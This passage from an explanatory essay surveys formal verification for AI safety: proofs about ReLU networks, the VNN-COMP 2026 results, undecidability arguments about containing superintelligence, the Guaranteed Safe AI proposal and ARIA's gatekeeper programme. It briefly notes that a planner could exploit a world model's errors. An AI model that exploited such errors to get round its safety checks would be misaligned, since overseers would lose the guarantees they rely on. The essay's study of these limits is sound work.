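Even a perfect implementation of RSS wouldn't prevent every crash. A car surrounded by others on a busy highway can't stop them from steering into it. RSS aims only to ensure that the car doesn't cause an accident and can compensate for reasonable mistakes by others. The Waymo car was in front in most of the two-vehicle rear-end crashes that the insurers studied, so a following-distance rule for that car would have done little to prevent them. Such a rule also wouldn't keep a car out of a closed freeway lane, as long as the car kept its distance from other vehicles there.

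Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes RSS more as a way to break safety into concrete conditions that people can check than as a method of driving. This seems the right way to judge it, because RSS turns a vague duty to drive carefully into a testable requirement for each situation it covers. The remaining risk lies in perception, the chosen values and situations that nobody has written rules for.

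### Proofs about a neural network

Other researchers try to prove properties of the learned model itself. They specify a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs, then look for a proof that the model's output meets the condition for every input in the set. The proof that bounded the résumé line's predictions was a simple example.

Most of these proofs concern networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, x): they pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. Consider a tiny network with one input x between −1 and 1 and the output

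y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

Suppose the requirement is that y never exceeds 1.5. A quick method calculates the range of each ReLU separately. Each gives a value between 0 and 1, so the method shows only that y is at most 2, which doesn't prove the requirement. The bound is loose because it ignores the fact that the two ReLUs can't both be positive at once. If the verifier splits the inputs at zero, one ReLU always outputs zero in each half, so y is at most 1 and the proof is complete. This method of calculating bounds and splitting the cases that remain unsettled is called branch and bound, and the best current tools use fast versions of it.

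Splitting can become very slow because each ReLU is either on or off, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Good bounds eliminate most of these in practice, but no known method is fast for every network.

Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Nobody has found a method that is always fast for any NP-complete problem, and a fast method for one would lead to fast methods for all the others. Another example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause might be "A or B or not C".

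A ReLU network can represent this puzzle. If 1 means true and 0 means false, the expression

1 − max(0, 1 − (A + B + 1 − C))

equals 1 when the clause is true and 0 when it is false. The network adds up the clauses, and further ReLUs detect inputs that aren't exactly 0 or 1. Proving that the total never reaches the number of clauses for any valid input is the same as proving that the puzzle has no solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every such puzzle.

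This describes the hardest cases, so a particular network may not be hard to verify. Developers can also train networks that are easier to check.

### Aircraft advice and the 2026 competition

The best-known example is a set of 45 networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs and about 13,000 parameters. It takes five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft and scores five instructions, such as turning left. The aircraft follows the instruction with the lowest score. An engineer can require, for example, that the network never advise carrying on as normal when another aircraft is close ahead and approaching.

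Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, used ten properties of these networks to set 186 problems. When researchers first tried the problems, some runs took days and others never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each problem.

The competition's main track had 3,373 problems from many fields. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, or 94 percent. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found an input that violated it in the other 1,182. The largest network was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The competition also included vision transformers, a newer type of network that is harder to verify, but two of these had only two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters each.

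The properties for image networks are much weaker than those for ACAS Xu, so parameter counts alone make this look more impressive than it is. An engineer can define "another aircraft is close ahead" with five numbers, but nobody can write down which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian. Researchers therefore start with a particular photograph and check whether small changes to its pixels could alter the label. A proof that they can't gives no assurance about other photographs, and some of the VGG16 problems allowed only one pixel to change.

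Even these limited proofs are often unavailable. Ladner and colleagues describe an image classifier trained to be easier to verify. It labelled 83.5 percent of test images correctly, but the verification tool α,β-CROWN could prove for only 66 percent that the label would stay the same if pixel brightness changed by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255. For a similar network trained and tested with changes of up to 8 steps, the figures were 57.2 and 35.5 percent.

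A proof also relies on the program that produced it. The organisers recorded 94 results from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from α,β-CROWN as incorrect or missing a valid counterexample. Many tools also treat numbers as exact, while computer chips round them, which can matter when an output is very close to the limit. In the long term, the organisers want every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check. This has become more pressing now that AI can write the verifiers. Researchers built Vibecheck, which came second, in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code. The organisers recorded no incorrect results for it, but few people would want to rely on such a tool without an independent check.

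### What undecidability rules out

Some critics argue that it is mathematically impossible to prove that AI is safe. They rely on Alan Turing's result that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

The same argument shows that no checker can always tell whether a program will ever do something harmful. Suppose such a checker existed. To find out whether a harmless program P stops, someone could write a new program that runs P and then does something harmful. The new program would do harm exactly when P stops, so the checker would settle a question that Turing proved no program can settle in general.

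In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used computability theory to argue that nobody can ensure that a sufficiently complex AI takes no unsafe action. In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge objected that many popular accounts took this to mean that complex AI systems can't be designed without unintended consequences. If that were true, the established field of formal verification would have little future.

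The result rules out a single method that gives the right answer for all programs, but people can still prove a property of a particular program, as the backup rule for the water tank shows. A checker may also return "unknown" for difficult programs, and developers can then reject those programs. A standard ReLU network avoids this difficulty because it performs a fixed number of steps and always stops. A computer could in principle always determine whether such a network has the property, though verification may take far too long.

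Formal verification has also had practical successes. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, points to seL4, the formally verified core of an operating system, which withstood sustained attacks by security testers on real systems, including a helicopter. Its designers wrote it so that they could prove things about it, which developers of learned systems rarely do.

### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this approach to much more capable AI. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), they propose that an AI system should come with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts:

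- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions could affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which provides a proof or a similar assurance that the system meets the specification in the world model.

The water tank has all three parts on a small scale. The world model describes the possible flows of water, the specification limits the water level, and the verifier is the program that marks unsafe states. RSS has a similar structure, with assumptions about braking as its world model. The proposal is ambitious because it would apply the same structure to systems that run power grids or plan scientific research.

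Critics argue that nobody can validate the world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson points out that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, he argues, engineers couldn't collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions to prove strong guarantees. Zac Hatfield-Dodds suggests in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that modelling biological harms would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

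The objection is serious because engineers can check a world model only against observations. If they infer the model from limited data, problems with sampling and distribution shift return, even if every later step is proved.

Supporters reply that the model doesn't have to be complete. Dalrymple and colleagues want it to cover the effects that matter for the specification and, where possible, to allow for more outcomes than could really occur. The tank's model does this by allowing for any pattern of use up to 1 litre a minute, so it doesn't have to predict when people will use water. In a reply to Dickson, Agustin Martinez Suñe adds that the specification can limit the probability of harm and that the approach doesn't depend on a failure rate of zero.

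These replies work well for tanks but much less well for people. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the proposal, asked how anyone could construct such a cautious model of human psychology. A model that allowed for every possible human reaction to a chatbot's answer would probably rule out every answer. Another commenter called the claim that useful models of this kind are feasible "risible", and argued that monitoring a system in use would be pointless if its guarantee were real. The second point seems wrong, because the guarantee holds only while the world behaves as the model allows, and a monitor can detect when the world no longer does.

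Some researchers hope that AI can learn the world model itself. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that a system could learn a predictive model and a simpler symbolic version for the verifier to analyse, and cites work that measures the error between such versions. But *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) warns that accurate predictions don't make a world model safe, because errors in its observations or memory can still lead to unsafe decisions. If the model's mistakes make an action look better than it is, a planner can also steer towards the rare situations in which the model is wrong.

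Developers of general-purpose AI can't yet offer proofs like these. The 2026 debate has turned partly to safety cases, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) examine in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, and partly to regulation. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) states OpenAI's support for mandatory national safety requirements.

### From power grids to firewalls

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple designed and first directed. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work, with mathematical guarantees, in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. Dalrymple hoped this would persuade governments and companies to release powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks the AI's outputs before they take effect.

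ARIA planned a single £18 million grant for an organisation to develop the machine learning for this, according to *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest*. It cancelled the grant in late 2025. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models were improving so fast that they would probably gain many of the necessary abilities without special funding. ARIA moved the money to software tools for writing and checking proofs.

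ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme then dropped a planned funding round for physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, wrote in the programme's May 2026 thesis that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme now invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, using AI to do much of the work. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group of testers attacks each system.

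Verified firewall software is a sensible place to start, because a firewall's world model mostly describes computers, which people designed and can describe precisely. But it avoids the harder problem, since a proof that AI-written code meets its specification does little to help with a learned model that has to recognise a pedestrian or predict a patient's glucose. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software but doesn't regard it as a substitute for work on the safety of AI itself.

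The tools may eventually help with both. Ammann's thesis still lists medical devices and transport among later applications, including systems that combine a main controller, a monitor and a verified backup. As AI writes more of the proofs, Ammann expects people to concentrate on checking the specifications and assumptions, since a proof can't reveal that someone specified the wrong thing. The programme is due to end in late 2027.
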